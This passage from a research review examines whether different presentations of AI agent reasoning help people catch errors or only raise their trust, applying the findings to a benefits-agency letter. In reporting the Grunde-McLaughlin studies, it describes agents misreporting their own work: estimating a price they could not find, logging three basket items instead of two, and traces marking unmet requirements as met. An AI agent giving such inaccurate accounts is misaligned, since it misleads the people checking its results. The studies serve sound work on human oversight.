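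In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, a research workshop proposal, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) argue that existing ways of explaining AI are inadequate for agents that plan many steps and act through tools. According to Vineis and colleagues, the proposal warns that showing people reasoning text can create an "illusion of explainability". The proposal doesn't test this claim, but several experiments have measured something close to that illusion.

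### Presentations that help people judge, and ones that only build trust

An explanation can make readers more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes. Three sets of studies bear on this.

- Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate how likely it was that a language model had answered a question correctly, using only its explanation.
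- Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each, in which participants checked the work of an agent that uses a web browser.
- Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people a model's reasoning in six formats, some with a planted error.

| Presentation | Source | Readers' judgement | Readers' confidence or trust |
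|---|---|---|---|
| A longer explanation | Steyvers and colleagues | No better at telling right answers from wrong ones | Higher |
| Wording that matches the model's own confidence | Steyvers and colleagues | Better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve | Closer to the model's real accuracy |
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Caught 39% of wrong results | Not scored |
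| A summary with links to screenshots | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Caught 52% of wrong results | Not scored |
| A list of requirements and assumptions | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Caught 65% of wrong results | Not scored |
| The same kind of list, linked to the full trace | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 77% of verdicts right, against 73% with the ordinary trace | Higher, above all when readers accepted a wrong result |
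| A plan, or a problem split into parts | Lim and colleagues | Worse for finding errors than simple step-by-step text, with more false alarms | High trust, but little willingness to check |

In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers then calculated how often readers had more confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Readers of long explanations scored 0.54, and readers who saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" scored 0.57. The difference is too small to mean much, but the long explanations, of roughly 60 to 115 words, made people more confident.

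The probability that a model assigned to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did when reading its normal explanations (scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, against about 0.6). The gap was smaller when the wording of the explanation matched that probability. Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting cases in which participants happened to see matching wording, not by running a separate trial. They also used older models, including GPT-3.5, and questions with short answers. An agent that works through dozens of steps has no single probability of this kind for its result.

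Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested people on tasks closer to what someone checking an agent would do. In their first study, people used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots as it works. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. In another task, the log showed three items in a shopping basket that contained two, and one participant believed it.

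The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks, and the list of requirements and assumptions did best. This list states what must be true for the result to be correct and what the agent assumed, such as that the family did not live in Washington state. The flowchart did worst, apparently because it drew attention to the overall process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could "follow a similar process", but this did not guarantee that the agent had carried it out properly.

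The differences are less certain than they look as percentages. The percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, and each summary came with different tasks, so easier questions could explain some of the gap. The list also took people the longest to use.

The third study corrected for this by balancing the tasks across conditions. Participants used either the ordinary display or a new one that combined the list with links to the trace. They gave the right verdict about as often with the new display (37 times out of 48) as with the old one (35 out of 48). They were faster at correctly rejecting wrong results with the new display, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271, but the study was too small to rule out chance. When they wrongly accepted a result, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

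The green ticks next to completed requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own trace, so it showed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Such a summary can make an agent's overclaim look like an independent check. Vineis and colleagues' method should be less vulnerable because it requires evidence for each requirement, but the "self-grounded" label could reintroduce the problem.

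Lim and colleagues tested six formats for reasoning traces, using traces that GPT-5 wrote for problems involving arithmetic, facts and logic. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, then planted one error in some of the traces. This let them separate the effect of the format from the effect of the answer. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step text. An agency that chose a format by asking applicants which one they liked could easily choose one that makes errors harder to find.

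Tools for people who build agents have shown some benefit. *XAgen*, which displays an agent's log visually and uses a judge model to flag likely errors, helped eight users locate failures more easily. But people who build agents can change a setting and try again, which an applicant can't do.

The studies favour stating uncertainty where it exists and listing the assumptions behind a result. The evidence for listing assumptions is only exploratory, though, and the advantage of doing so mostly disappeared in the better-controlled study. The studies give no reason to make explanations longer, and some reason to be wary of neat plans and rows of ticks.

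These participants were mostly paid online volunteers or employees of a large technology company, and none of them was checking a decision about their own life. The results may therefore be too pessimistic for Novak in one respect. Steyvers and colleagues' participants seldom knew enough to improve on the model's answers. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Novak has information that the agent lacks, because she knows that her employer pays the €600 once a year.

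A letter could use that knowledge by listing the two payments the agent counted, stating that the agent assumed both arrive every month, and asking her to correct this if it is wrong. This would also fit the Court of Justice's demand for a concise and intelligible explanation better than a long account of the agent's steps. Such letters may not work, so before sending them to everyone, the agency could give a few dozen volunteers letters about their own finances, half of them with a planted mistake, and count how many people find it.
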